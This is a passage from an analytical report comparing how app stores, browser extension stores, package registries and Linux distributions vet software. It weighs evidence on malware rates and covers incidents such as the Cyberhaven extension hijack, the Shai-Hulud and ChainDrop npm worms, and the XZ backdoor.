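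Some attackers bypassed the App Store even when it was supposedly exclusive. Apple's Enterprise Program lets companies give internal apps to their staff without App Review. Vumetric's *Spyware vendor targets iOS and Android in Italy and Kazakhstan* (2022) describes spyware that ran on iPhones without any alert because it carried the certificate of a company in that program.

No one outside Apple knows how often malware passes App Review. Apple said that it evaluated 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected over 2 million. Heer (2026), in *Government Malware Was Just Sitting in Apple’s App Store for Months*, suspects that the second number covers rejections for any reason, since it is unlikely that more than a fifth of submissions are fraudulent. Apple also counted nearly 59,000 "bait-and-switch" apps. The rejections and the bait-and-switch apps are all cases that Apple caught, so they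 don't show how many it missed. Tsai, a Mac developer, argues that researchers examine so little of the store that there must be many more apps like UltraMob. Heer (2026), in *Is the App Store ‘Infested’ With Malicious Apps?*, thinks Tsai is probably right, but doubts that a typical user who downloads an app at random is likely to encounter malware.

### The opening in Europe and Japan

The European Union's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology platforms, ended the App Store's exclusivity in the EU in March 2024. iPhone owners there can now install apps from other stores, which Apple calls alternative marketplaces, and from the websites of developers Apple has authorised. Epic opened its own marketplace that August, as eMarketer noted. Japan's smartphone act, which took full effect in December 2025, also requires Apple to allow other marketplaces but does not require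 it to allow installation from websites.

Apple kept a large part of its review. Every iPhone app must pass notarization, whatever its source, and the iPhone version is much stricter than the Mac's. MacRumors' *This is How Notarization Will Work for iOS Apps* (2024) reports that an automatic scan looks for malware and a person then checks whether the app works as advertised. The rules forbid apps from downloading executable code or from collecting private data without the user's knowledge. Apple also signs and encrypts the apps, and marketplaces need its authorisation.

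| Route | Apple-issued signature | Malware scan | Human review | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone, App Store | Required | Yes | Yes, against all store rules | Required |
| iPhone, EU marketplace or website | Required | Yes | Yes, against a shorter list | Required |
| Mac, outside the App Store | Required by default | Yes, by default | No | Optional |

Europe's arrangement, which separates Apple's review from Apple's store, is therefore close to what the judge in the Epic case described. Europe has not tried unrestricted sideloading, so its results provide little evidence of how that would affect iPhones.

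No malware case in the alternative marketplaces comparable to XcodeGhost, SparkCat or UltraMob has become widely known. This is weak evidence that they are safe, because they appear to have few users. Setapp Mobile, one of the better-known ones, closed in February 2026 after less than two years.

The absence of malware cases in the alternative marketplaces is weak evidence that they are as safe as the App Store, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that the App Store handles 1,000 times as many installs as all the marketplaces together, and that researchers find five malware cases in it over two years. If an install from a marketplace were ten times as risky, and researchers looked equally hard at both, they would expect to find 0.05 cases in the marketplaces and would have about a 95% chance of finding none. If the marketplaces were exactly as safe as the App Store, that chance would be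 over 99%. Small stores also offer attackers little reward, so the malware rate could rise if more people used them.

Comparing the share of iPhones with a harmful app inside and outside the EU would be more informative, as a similar comparison would be for Android's staged controls. But Federighi's testimony suggests that Apple did not collect the necessary data, at least in 2021.

### The dispute over exclusivity

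Apple maintains that the opening has made iPhones less safe, and says in its security guide that the new channels bring "a lower level of security". At a 16-week trial in Melbourne, its witnesses argued that Apple had to block sideloading and other stores to prevent malware and fraud, MLex reported. A scammer can send victims to one careless store even if the others are careful.

That reasoning is sound for stores that do their own checking, and Android's figures for different markets support it. It is weaker where Apple checks every app. In 2021 Federighi warned that with sideloading "no human policy review could be enforced", yet Apple now enforces one on apps that it does not distribute. Apple's remaining case rests on the difference between this review, called notarization, and App Review. Tsai quotes Apple as saying that notarization protects users from "egregious fraud", which implies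 that lesser fraud may pass. Apple examines apps under both sets of rules, so it could publish how many pass notarization but fail App Review on safety grounds, which would roughly measure what exclusivity adds.

In a 2022 letter to US senators considering bills to open up app stores, Bruce Schneier, the security expert who wrote about SparkCat, called Apple's security claims false and self-interested. He argued that an exclusive store cannot protect users from every risk and often keeps out tools that would make them safer. SparkCat and UltraMob support his first point, but a store can let some malware through and still be safer than the alternatives. His second point is harder for Apple to answer, because malware counts don't measure the protection users lose when a store excludes a useful app. In 2017, for example, Apple removed VPN apps, which encrypt internet traffic, from its store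 in China.

The Digital Markets Act lets Apple protect the integrity of its devices, but only through measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate, and Apple has to justify them. In April 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the act, took the preliminary view that Apple had not done so. It objected to a fee on developers who use the new channels, to strict eligibility rules, and to installation steps that it considered needlessly burdensome and confusing. Apple presents such steps as warnings that users need. The steps also help to keep the marketplaces small, which prolongs the shortage of evidence about whether the warnings are justified.

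## Browser extension stores: Chrome and Firefox

Chrome went from open to more closed, the opposite of the iPhone. Browser extensions are small programs that add features such as ad blocking or translation, and other software could once install them in Chrome from outside Google's store. Google stopped this for most people on Windows in May 2014, and a year later it published a figure on the effect. Extensions resemble agent tools more than phone apps do, because most are small, an update can reach users within hours, and they work inside accounts the user has already logged in to.

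### What an extension can reach

Every extension includes a manifest, a file that lists the permissions it needs. Some permissions give access to browser features and data, such as the user's cookies or most visited sites, while others name the web addresses where the extension may work (Hsu, Tran and Fass, *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, 2024). A single entry can cover every address. On pages at the permitted addresses, the extension can run a script that reads and changes what the user sees.

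A grammar checker with access to all sites can read drafts in the user's webmail to check them, but the same access would let it read a bank statement. A strong password and a code sent to the user's phone don't prevent this, because the extension acts after the user has logged in. If it can also read cookies, it can copy the one that keeps the user logged in, and an attacker may then get into the account from another computer without a password.

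Chrome checks for new versions of extensions every few hours and installs them without asking the user, unless a new version needs access that calls for a further warning. An extension that had broad access from the start can therefore change its purpose completely without the user noticing. Automatic updates also deliver security fixes quickly, but only if the developer writes them. Hsu and colleagues found that 60% of the extensions in the store had never been updated. They also looked at a group of extensions with flaws that researchers had disclosed in 2021, and found that half were still listed and vulnerable two years later.

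### Google's block on outside installs

Many Windows programs used to come with a companion extension, and Chrome would ask the user whether to enable it. In a post on the Chromium Blog (2013), Google wrote that attackers were bypassing this prompt to install extensions that replaced the new-tab page or changed other settings. Such extensions were a leading cause of complaints from Windows users, and Google had little power over them because they weren't in its store. Google announced that ordinary Windows versions of Chrome would accept only extensions from the Chrome Web Store. The rule took effect in late May 2014 (Weiss, 2014, *Google Works to Defend Chrome Extensions from Malware*). Developers could still load their own extensions for testing, and companies could still install internal ones.

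A year later, Chromium Blog's *Continuing to protect Chrome users from malicious extensions* (2015) reported a 75% drop in customer support requests for help uninstalling unwanted extensions. Unlike most comparisons between stores, this figure covers extensions from any source, so requests would probably not have fallen so far if attackers had simply moved the same extensions into the store.

But requests for help are only a loose measure of infections. They could also have fallen because the remaining malware was harder to notice, or because attackers had switched to Windows programs that alter the browser without using an extension. Part of the drop probably came from Chrome disabling many extensions already installed from outside the store, since few people need help removing something that has stopped working. Requests from Mac users, whom the block didn't yet cover, would have made a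 useful comparison.

The 75% figure is also weak evidence about review, because the block targeted extensions that users had never chosen, and Chrome could have stopped silent installation without making the store the only source. Attackers soon got around the block by using malicious software to force users onto Chrome's developer channel, an early version for testing that Google had exempted. In 2015 Google extended the block to the developer channel and to Macs.

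Google then addressed a problem with extensions already in the store. Developers could put a button on their own websites that installed an extension without a visit to its store page, and some used misleading pages to get people to click. Chromium Blog's *Further protecting users from deceptive or confusing inline installation* (2018) reported that fewer than 3% of extensions still did this, but that they drew 90% more complaints on average than the rest. It also reported that complaints had fallen by 65% since Google began disabling the button in such cases. A later Chromium Blog post reported that removing the button for all extensions helped to cut complaints about unwanted extensions by another 18%. Complaint figures have the weaknesses already discussed, but these suggest that how people reach an approved item affects how many bad installs a catalogue produces.

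### What Chrome's review catches

The best account of the review itself comes from people who worked on it. Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues (2015), in *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions*, described WebEval, the system that Google used to examine extensions submitted to the store from 2012 to 2015. It worked roughly as follows:

1. Software read the extension's code and manifest for suspicious features.
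2. The system ran the extension in an isolated browser, visited popular sites as a user would, and recorded what the extension did.
3. It checked the developer's record, including any earlier extensions.
4. A statistical model combined these signals into a verdict, and human experts checked the suspicious cases.

Over three years, Google detected 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly 10% of all the extensions developers submitted. It removed half of them within 25 minutes of their creation. Jagpal and colleagues report a detection rate of 96.5%, but such a rate can only include malicious extensions that Google eventually learned about.

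Most of the harm came from the fewer than 100 extensions that escaped immediate detection. They infected more than 50 million users, an average of over 500,000 each. The review removed nearly all the malicious extensions when they had almost no installs, but the few it missed had time to gain users. An extension that can get past the review may also be better made, and so more likely to attract users. Halving the number of misses could therefore have helped users far more than raising detections from 9,523 to 20,000.

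Researchers outside Google, Hsu and colleagues, later identified 10,426 extensions that Google had removed from the Chrome Web Store for malware between July 2020 and May 2023. They used records from ChromeStats, a service that copies the store's listings once a day. On average, 380 days passed between an extension's last update and its removal. One extension, TeleApp, had gone eight and a half years without an update when Google removed it.

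Hsu and colleagues' mean exposure of 380 days and Jagpal and colleagues' median removal time of 25 minutes describe different sets of extensions. An extension that Google rejects or removes within minutes will usually never appear in a daily copy of the store, so Hsu and colleagues' data consist largely of extensions that review missed at first. Jagpal and colleagues' data also include the many that never had a real chance to spread. In addition, a few very slow removals can raise a mean considerably but hardly affect a median. Review may have become worse between 2015 and 2020, but these figures can't establish that.

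Hsu and colleagues regard the 380 days as a lower bound, because an extension may have been harmful before its last update. But the figure could be too high in some cases, because an extension that loads material from a server can become harmful later without an update.

The malicious extensions had a combined 280 million users, based on how many each had when it was removed. This total differs from the number of people affected because it counts someone with three malicious extensions three times and leaves out anyone who uninstalled one before Google removed it. A quarter of the malicious extensions had more than 5,000 users, whereas three quarters of the benign ones had 220 or fewer. Ratings gave users no useful warning, because about half of the malicious extensions had none and the median score of the others was almost 5 out of 5.

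Google said in June 2024 that less than 1% of installs from the store that year "were found to include malware", which sounds much more reassuring. Vumetric's *Risk of installing dodgy extensions from Chrome store* (2024) compares this with the 280 million to argue that Google was playing down the risk. Both numbers could be right. Chrome's extensions had about 1.6 billion active users in total, again with double counting, and 1% of that would be 16 million. More importantly, Google's figure covers only malware that had been found by then. If malicious extensions that pass review stay listed for about a year, Google had not yet found many of those that people installed that spring.

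Some of the misses look avoidable. Hsu and colleagues found nine screenshot extensions with an identical background script. Google removed three of them for breaking its policies, each on a different date over two months, although none had changed in the meantime. One publisher of new-tab wallpapers accounted for 1,041 of the malware removals, about a tenth of the total, and still had 434 extensions in the store. *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) reached a similar conclusion by separately comparing extensions' behaviour. It found that 86% of those that broke the store's rules closely resembled something Google had already examined.

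However, more automation would not be a simple remedy. *It's not Easy* (2025) trained classifiers on thousands of known malicious extensions, and they were about 98% accurate in laboratory tests. When run on some 35,000 newer extensions from the store, the same classifiers flagged more than 1,000, but the researchers could confirm only 68 as malicious. Extensions change over time, and attackers adapt to what reviewers look for. Hsu and colleagues noticed that malicious extensions seldom requested access to all websites, a request that prompts closer review. Many instead listed dozens of Google's national search addresses.

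### Trusted extensions that turned harmful

Cyberhaven sells software that stops confidential data from leaving companies, and its Chrome extension is part of the product. On December 24, 2024, an employee received a phishing email at the support address listed in Chrome's store. A link in the email led to a genuine Google page, where the employee unknowingly gave an outside application called "Privacy Policy Extension" permission to publish for the company. According to Cyberhaven (2024), the attacker never obtained the employee's password. The account had two-factor authentication and Google's strongest protection programme, but no two-factor prompt appeared.

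The attacker copied the clean extension, added code and uploaded it as a new version, which passed the store's review. The added code fetched a list of target websites from the attacker's server. On the machines Cyberhaven examined, the target was Facebook. When a logged-in user visited the site, the extension sent the attacker cookies, an access token and details of any advertising accounts.

Ting (2024), Cyberhaven's chief executive, reports in *Cyberhaven's Chrome extension security incident and what we're doing about it* that malicious code in the company's extension was active for about 25 hours over Christmas and reached browsers that updated automatically in that period. Cyberhaven's own security team found it. Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) adds that investigators identified more than 30 other extensions, with over 2.6 million users between them, that the same campaign may have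 compromised. The attack could have reached all of these users, but the attackers probably took data from far fewer.

Cyberhaven decided to host the extension itself and have its desktop software check that nobody had altered it. It complained that the store offered publishers few security controls and did not let them sign their own extensions. For this publisher, at least, the curated store had become the weak point. Google has since added an option that makes the store reject any new version the developer has not signed. An attacker who gains permission to publish would then also need the signing key.

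Such a key would not have helped against ShadyPanda, the security company Koi's name for a group whose extensions had reached 4.3 million installs. The Hacker News (2025) describes five of the extensions that began as legitimate programs and had 300,000 installs when they received harmful updates in mid-2024. From then on, they contacted a server every hour and downloaded and ran whatever code it supplied. They also recorded every website the user visited. Most of the 4.3 million installs belonged to a separate spyware operation by the same group.

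One of the five, Clean Master, was both "Featured" and "Verified". Koi's researcher, quoted in Information Age's *Four million browsers infected with spyware*, thinks the group spent years building trust in order to exploit it with a single update. Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* notes that the extensions had worked normally since 2018. That history would also fit a publisher who started honestly and later found a more profitable use for the installs. Either way, reviewers in 2018 had nothing malicious to find.

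About a year and a half passed between the harmful update and Koi's report, compared with 25 hours for Cyberhaven. Cyberhaven had reason to look for an intruder, but ShadyPanda's publisher was itself the attacker, so detection depended on the stores or on outsiders. Chrome's current extension format, Manifest V3, requires developers to put all code into the package that Google reviews. This is a sensible response to this kind of hourly download, but Google must still spot a harmful update among thousands of ordinary ones.

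Badges may even increase the damage by drawing people to an extension before it becomes malicious. In an earlier case, Koi Security's *Google and Microsoft Trusted Them* started from one colour picker, which had a verified badge and a featured place in the store, and traced 18 malicious extensions with 2.3 million users. Koi sells tools for controlling which extensions a company's staff can install, and it publicises the most striking failures. Its cases show that a badge doesn't guarantee that an extension is safe, but without the number of badged extensions that stayed harmless, they can't show whether badged extensions are riskier or safer than others.

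### Extensions that collect AI conversations

Attackers have also begun using extensions to collect chatbot conversations. In December 2025 Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free privacy extension with a Featured badge and some six million Chrome users, was copying its users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants. An update in July 2025 had added the function, which was on by default and worked even when the VPN was off. Several other extensions from the same publisher did the same, bringing the total to more than eight million users.

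The publisher's privacy policy mentioned the collection of AI prompts and answers, so a lawyer might hesitate to call the extension malware. But people who had installed it before July 2025 had agreed to different terms. Collecting this data did not require a new permission prompt in Chrome, because the extension could already read the pages they visited.

Other extensions present themselves as AI tools from the beginning. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025) draws on a collection of 5,551 AI-themed extensions that appeared in the store over nine months, and describes impostors that secretly sent out sensitive data or redirected users' traffic. SecurityWeek's *Over 300 Malicious Chrome Extensions Caught Leaking or Stealing User Data* reports a group of 30 supposed assistants with more than 260,000 downloads. They shared code and servers, and half extracted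 email text from Gmail. One loaded its main panel as a web page from the operator's server, so the operator could change what the extension did without submitting anything to Google, much as the developer of a remote connector can.

### The largest cases of 2026

The security company Socket described what appears to be the largest campaign reported in 2026 in October of that year. In *Searchjacked*, Tuckner (2026) found 319 extensions with 13.4 million users that hijacked searches, captured the queries and earned referral payments from Yahoo and Bing. The harm to each user is small compared with a stolen bank login. Jagpal and colleagues observed in 2015 that people behind malicious extensions made their money from web traffic and tracking, and rarely from bank theft. That business was still viable at very large scale eleven years later, after several changes to Chrome's rules.

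Q Continuum, a research group, had reported a higher number in February. It tested the 32,000 most popular Chrome extensions by loading longer and longer web addresses in the browser and measuring the outgoing traffic. If the traffic grew in step with the address, the extension was almost certainly sending the address to somebody. The test found 287 such extensions, with 37.4 million users. But heise online's *Popular Chrome extensions spy on users* points out that the largest, from the antivirus company Avast, sends addresses away to check whether the sites are dangerous. The 37.4 million figure counts people whose browsing history leaves their computer, and only an unknown share of those installs is malicious.

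Two cases from the summer involved Microsoft's Edge browser, which can run the same extensions. Microsoft removed 119 extensions that had hidden harmful code in images and fonts and had been downloaded 2.6 million times since 2021, according to Hale (2026) in *Microsoft takes down over 100 malicious Edge extensions*. In July, Google and Microsoft both withdrew ModHeader, a well-known web developer tool with 1.6 million installs. It had been sending the names of visited sites to an outside server, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts get Google, Microsoft to pull trusted ModHeader*.

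### Firefox: signing for all, close review for a few

Mozilla faced the same problem with silent installs and chose a different solution. Since 2016, the standard version of Firefox has run only extensions signed by Mozilla. A developer uploads the extension, Mozilla checks it automatically, and the developer can then list it in Mozilla's store or distribute the signed file from any website. This is close to what the judge in the Epic case had in mind for iPhones. Mozilla has a copy of every version and can remotely disable any that turns out to be harmful.

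The automatic checks are light, and human reviewers examine most extensions only after publication, if at all. The signature mainly makes an extension traceable, but it also creates a single point of failure. When one of Mozilla's certificates expired in May 2019, Firefox disabled nearly everyone's extensions, including those that people relied on for security.

Mozilla vets roughly a hundred extensions much more closely through its Recommended programme, which began in 2019. Staff select these extensions for quality and safety, review the code of each one before it joins, and review every update before users receive it. Other extensions in the store carry a notice that Mozilla doesn't actively monitor their security.

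This tier differs from a badge like Clean Master's because reviewers check updates. A person who compared the new Cyberhaven version with the old one would have seen an added file that collected data from a website and sent it to an unfamiliar server. ShadyPanda's hourly download would also have been hard to justify. Review delays updates, including urgent security fixes, and takes a good deal of skilled labour. Mozilla can do this for a hundred extensions but hardly for the tens of thousands in its store.

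An incident in August 2018, the year before the programme began, shows why the code review matters. A Mozilla blog post recommended Web Security, an extension with more than 200,000 users. Readers soon discovered that the extension was sending the web addresses its users visited to a server in Germany. Mozilla withdrew the recommendation and removed the extension along with about 20 others. Firefox's ordinary listings have also contained malware since then, including GhostPoster, a group of extensions that hid harmful code in their icons.

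It is harder to establish whether the Recommended tier has a lower rate of compromise, because Jagpal and colleagues and Hsu and colleagues studied only Chrome's store. Even if no Recommended extension had been compromised, the extra review might not be the reason, since Mozilla chooses established extensions with good reputations. About 4% of the extensions in Hsu and colleagues' data were removed as malware, so a hundred extensions chosen at random from Chrome's store would have produced about four cases in three years. But if the rate among established, reputable extensions were 0.5% without the extra review, a hundred of them would have about a 60% chance of producing no cases.

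A fairer test would follow extensions of similar size and age that Mozilla considered for the programme but didn't admit. Mozilla could also publish how many updates to Recommended extensions its reviewers have blocked for containing harmful code. Each blocked update would be an attack that users of an ordinary extension would probably have received automatically.

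## Software packages: npm and PyPI compared with reviewed Linux repositories

Mozilla's staff can review every update for only about a hundred extensions. A Linux distribution is an operating system that volunteers or a company assemble from separately written programs. Distributions have long kept a person between author and user for tens of thousands of packages. Nobody has that role at npm and PyPI, the catalogues that most JavaScript and Python programmers use.

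### How one install brings in many packages

A package is a bundle of reusable code, and a registry is an online catalogue of packages. A programmer whose app needs to fetch data from the web can install axios, a JavaScript package for that purpose, with one command. A tool called a package manager then downloads axios, the packages it relies on, and whatever those rely on, all of which are dependencies of the app. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) repeats an older estimate that using an average npm package means trusting 79 others.

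Most projects accept a range of versions for each dependency. The package manager picks the newest version in that range unless a lockfile specifies the exact versions from an earlier install. Many projects also run a bot, such as GitHub's Dependabot, that proposes new versions as they appear. Until July 2026, npm also ran install scripts by default. These are commands in a package that run during installation, with all the permissions of the person installing it.

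Anyone can open an account on npm or PyPI and publish a package. A new release is available worldwide within seconds (Nesbitt, 2026, *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*), and a bot may pass it to a project before any human has looked at it. The registries remove malware once somebody finds it.

### Malicious packages under misleading names

An attacker with no access to an existing package can publish a new one and hope that people install it by mistake. Its name may be a likely misspelling of a popular package's name, or it may copy the name of a package that a company uses only internally, so that a badly configured package manager fetches the public package instead. Microsoft (2026) found 33 npm packages that copied internal names in this way, published over two days in May.

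Early counts of malicious packages were small. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) gathered 174 from real attacks on npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the Ruby language's registry, between 2015 and 2019. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (Duan and colleagues, 2020) searched the same three registries automatically and reported 339 suspicious packages. The registries confirmed 278 of them, including three with more than 100,000 downloads. The second study found more because it used a different search method, so its higher total is weak evidence that attacks were increasing.

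Three recent studies of PyPI give a denominator.

| Study | Packages examined | Malicious packages found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MalGuard* | 64,348 in 39 days | 113 | 0.18% |
| *One Detector Fits All* | 91,949 in 37 days | about 92 | 0.10% |
| *Cutting the Gordian Knot* | 8,249 in three months | 219 | 2.7% |

*MalGuard* (2025) and *One Detector Fits All* (2025) both found between two and three malicious packages a day. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found about the same number, but as a share of the packages examined, its figure is at least fifteen times as high. It examined only new packages, whereas the other two studies examined so many that their totals probably include new versions of existing packages. All three counts of malicious packages are lower bounds, because each study could count only those its own detector flagged.

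Counts of malicious packages vary even more. Sonatype, which sells protection against them, found over 454,000 new ones in 2025. GitHub, which owns npm, added about 6,500 npm malware warnings to its public database in the year to May 2026. The two counts cover different registries and periods, but the companies probably also use different criteria for what to count, given the seventyfold gap.

Most of these packages reach few people. The 219 in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* had about 39,500 downloads in total, an average of about 180 each, and some of those downloads will have come from mirrors and security scanners that copy everything new. A few packages are downloaded far more often. Tenable, a security company, describes an npm package called ambar-src that had about 50,000 downloads before its removal in February 2026. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader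 in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) reports another with millions of downloads, though the package's publisher may have inflated that number.

An obscure malicious package can also stay up for years. *CHASE* (2026) reports that one that stole passwords for Amazon's cloud service was on PyPI from March 2021 until November 2024 and had 37,100 downloads. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight npm packages from a campaign that began in August 2023.

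### Takeovers of popular packages

Attackers reach far more people by hijacking a package that is already in use than by publishing a new one. Researchers at Databricks, a data company, studied about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* reports that 7% were hijacked legitimate packages, but these made up more than 99% of the "download exposure".

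Exposure here means a package's monthly downloads, which overstates the effect of a hijacked version that is available for only a few hours. The imbalance remains after correcting for this. axios has about 100 million downloads a week, or 1.8 million in an average three hours, which is roughly how long attackers' versions of it were available in March 2026. Even if lockfiles and other limits kept 99% of those downloads on clean versions, 18,000 would have been malicious, a hundred times the average for the PyPI packages above.

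The largest hijacking by download count took place on September 8, 2025. An attacker phished one package maintainer and published altered versions of chalk, debug and other small packages used in a huge number of JavaScript programs. Palo Alto Networks' *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack Puts Billions of Weekly Downloads at Risk* (2025) counts 18 affected packages with a combined 2.6 billion downloads a week. Inside a web app, the added code replaced cryptocurrency addresses so that payments went to the attacker, who reportedly earned very little. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, the altered versions were live for about two hours.

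About a week later, the first self-replicating worm, Shai-Hulud, appeared on npm. It searched an infected developer's computer for credentials, including the token that lets a program publish to npm, and used that token to publish infected versions of the developer's own packages. Anyone who installed one of those versions could then spread the worm through their own packages.

A second version of the worm did more damage in November 2025. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites the monitoring company Datadog, which counted 796 infected packages with over 20 million weekly downloads. The worm posted stolen credentials to public GitHub repositories, where other criminals could collect them. Its code was meant to destroy the files in the user's home folder if it could neither spread nor send anything out, though nobody has shown how often that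 happened. Cloudsmith, which sells package hosting, estimates that 487 organisations lost about 14,000 secrets.

Thieves used some of those secrets to steal money. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Software supply chain report* links Shai-Hulud to the loss of $8.5 million by users of Trust Wallet, a cryptocurrency wallet. The thieves used a key to the company's Chrome Web Store account to publish a malicious update of its extension, so an infection in an open registry led to a compromise in a curated store.

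### The attacks of 2026

The axios attack of March 31, 2026, began with a maintainer's stolen npm token. The two malicious versions installed a program that let the attacker remotely control Windows, macOS and Linux computers. Estimates of how long these versions were available range from three to four hours. In the same month, a group called TeamPCP collected 78,330 secrets from 2,186 organisations in five days, according to StepSecurity, a company that sells protection for build systems. Build systems are the servers that turn source code into finished software, and they often hold the passwords needed to publish it.

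Later attacks targeted build systems directly. In May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript libraries, through the project's own release process (Anderson, 2026). On June 1, other attackers used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to compromise at least 32 of the company's packages. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, estimates that these packages together had only about 80,000 downloads a week.

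ChainDrop, a worm that appeared in early August, combined this way in with Shai-Hulud's way of spreading. The Russian-language report *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026) gives the sequence:

1. The attackers compromised the automated process that builds keyv, a data-storage package, and published a malicious version 6.0.0.
2. When someone installed an infected package, an install script downloaded and started the worm.
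3. The worm searched more than 140 file locations, and the memory of build servers, for credentials.
4. Wherever it found an npm token, it published infected versions of the packages under development on that machine.
5. It also edited the settings of coding tools, including the agents Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, so that it would keep running.

The same report counts 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages. Aikido, another security company, found more than 1,300 affected packages, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*.

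*ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the most alarming figure, but the two billion needs careful interpretation. Nearly all of it comes from three packages, keyv, flat-cache and file-entry-cache, which have about 154, 150 and 148 million weekly downloads. These numbers are so similar because file-entry-cache depends on flat-cache, which depends on keyv, so one install usually counts three times. Projects that use version 4 or 5 of keyv also don't normally move to version 6 unless someone decides to upgrade.

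npm had more incidents than PyPI in 2026, although both are open. Rubrik Zero Labs, whose parent company sells data protection, traced 156 of 311 incidents with a known registry to npm and about 22 to PyPI. npm also has more than three million packages to PyPI's 640,000 or so, which accounts for most of the difference.

### How Linux distributions vet packages

On Debian, one of the oldest Linux distributions, a program's author can't publish directly to users. A Debian maintainer, whose identity and work other members have checked, adapts the author's release to the system and uploads it to a section called unstable. A separate team inspects packages that are new to Debian, mainly for licensing problems.

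The package then waits two to ten days before it can move to the next section, testing. Nesbitt (2026), in *Unfinished Work in Package Security*, notes that the package must also build successfully, be compatible with its dependencies and have no serious known bugs. About every two years, Debian freezes testing, fixes what it can and releases the result as stable, the version that most servers run. After that, stable gets little besides security fixes and important repairs.

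This process nearly eliminates attacks that rely on misleading package names, because a stranger can't add a package and users don't choose among millions of entries. It also makes an author's stolen password much less useful. Nesbitt believes that maintainers tend to notice crude attacks, such as a hidden script that downloads a program. That is plausible for most of the npm attacks, but maintainers don't read every line of every release, and no study has measured how much malware they stop.

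The process also has drawbacks. Software in Debian's stable version can be two years old or more, which many web developers would find unacceptable, and most npm packages could never attract a volunteer to maintain them. The distributions' good record also comes partly from choosing established software.

Arch Linux, a distribution for more technical users, allows a comparison between curated and open repositories whose users and package tools are largely the same. Its official repositories contain packages that approved maintainers build and sign. Anyone with an account can add build instructions to the Arch User Repository (AUR), and Arch warns people to read these instructions before using them. Arch has no frozen stable version, and new releases typically reach users within days.

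In July 2025, a newcomer uploaded three AUR packages that posed as fixes for, or patched versions of, the browsers Firefox, LibreWolf and Zen but installed a remote-control program. Arch's maintainers removed them after about two days and told anyone who had installed them to check for an infection. In 2018, someone adopted an abandoned AUR package for a PDF reader and added malicious commands. Neither method works in the official repositories, where a newcomer can't publish or take over a package.

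It's hard to say how much safer this makes an official package, because the number of people who installed the three fake browsers is unknown and many AUR users want unusual software that no official maintainer has packaged. The official repositories also distributed a carefully prepared backdoor in open-source software in early 2024.

### The XZ backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that nearly every Linux system includes. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it in his spare time. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. In 2022 other accounts, which may have belonged to the same operation, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. He did, and by early 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

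The attack came with version 5.6.0 on February 24, 2024. Part of the malicious code was in files that looked like damaged test data. The instructions for extracting it were in the release archive that distributions download but not in the public source history, so anyone who reviewed only that history would have missed them, as Nesbitt points out. Release archives for this kind of software normally contain extra generated files, so a difference between the archive and the source history wasn't suspicious in itself.

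The backdoor activated only in packages for common Debian- or Red Hat-style systems on ordinary PC processors. Several of these distributions modify their remote-login program, SSH, in a way that makes it load XZ's compression library. On those machines, the backdoor changed how SSH checked keys, so anyone with the attacker's secret key could have run commands with full control of the computer, without an account on it.

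Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was measuring a database's performance on Debian's unstable version when he noticed that SSH logins used too much processor time and took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on March 29, 34 days after the release.

By then the affected versions had reached Debian's unstable and testing sections, test versions of Fedora, and distributions that update continuously, such as openSUSE Tumbleweed, Kali and Arch. The backdoor apparently couldn't work on Arch, because Arch's SSH doesn't load the XZ library. Debian stable, Red Hat Enterprise Linux and the released versions of Ubuntu never included the backdoor, and nobody has confirmed a victim.

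The distributions' maintainers trusted releases from the author, who was the attacker. Neither their review nor Debian's delay of two to ten days stopped the backdoor. The much longer path to a stable release did protect most servers, but Freund discovered the backdoor less than four weeks before two stable releases, Fedora 40 and Ubuntu 24.04, were due in late April 2024.

The XZ attacker was unusually patient and exploited the weakest point in the system, a tired volunteer maintainer. A similar attack hit npm in 2018, when the new maintainer of event-stream added a dependency that later carried code to steal from users of a cryptocurrency wallet. A package's original publisher can also betray its users, as happened in 2025 with postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email.

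### Login rules and verified builds

Open registries have adopted several controls that don't require anyone to read the code, most obviously stronger logins. In December 2025, npm cancelled its old non-expiring tokens, and it now asks for a second factor, such as a code from a phone, for sensitive actions. But a fake login page can collect that code along with the password, and developers can still create 90-day tokens that skip the second factor, as OffSeq's *npm’s Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* notes. Login rules also didn't stop Jia Tan, who had been given legitimate access.

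Trusted publishing is designed to eliminate stored tokens. The developer tells the registry which build process, in which code repository, may publish the package. Each time that process runs, it proves its identity and receives short-lived permission to publish. The registry can also attach provenance, a signed record of where and how the package was built.

In December 2024, an attack on Ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition, showed the benefits and limits of provenance. The attackers planted malicious files in a cache of reusable files that the real build process later used. The first malicious releases therefore had genuine provenance, which helped investigators work out where the break-in had happened. The attackers published a later batch with an old token, and investigators could tell those releases were irregular because they had no provenance.

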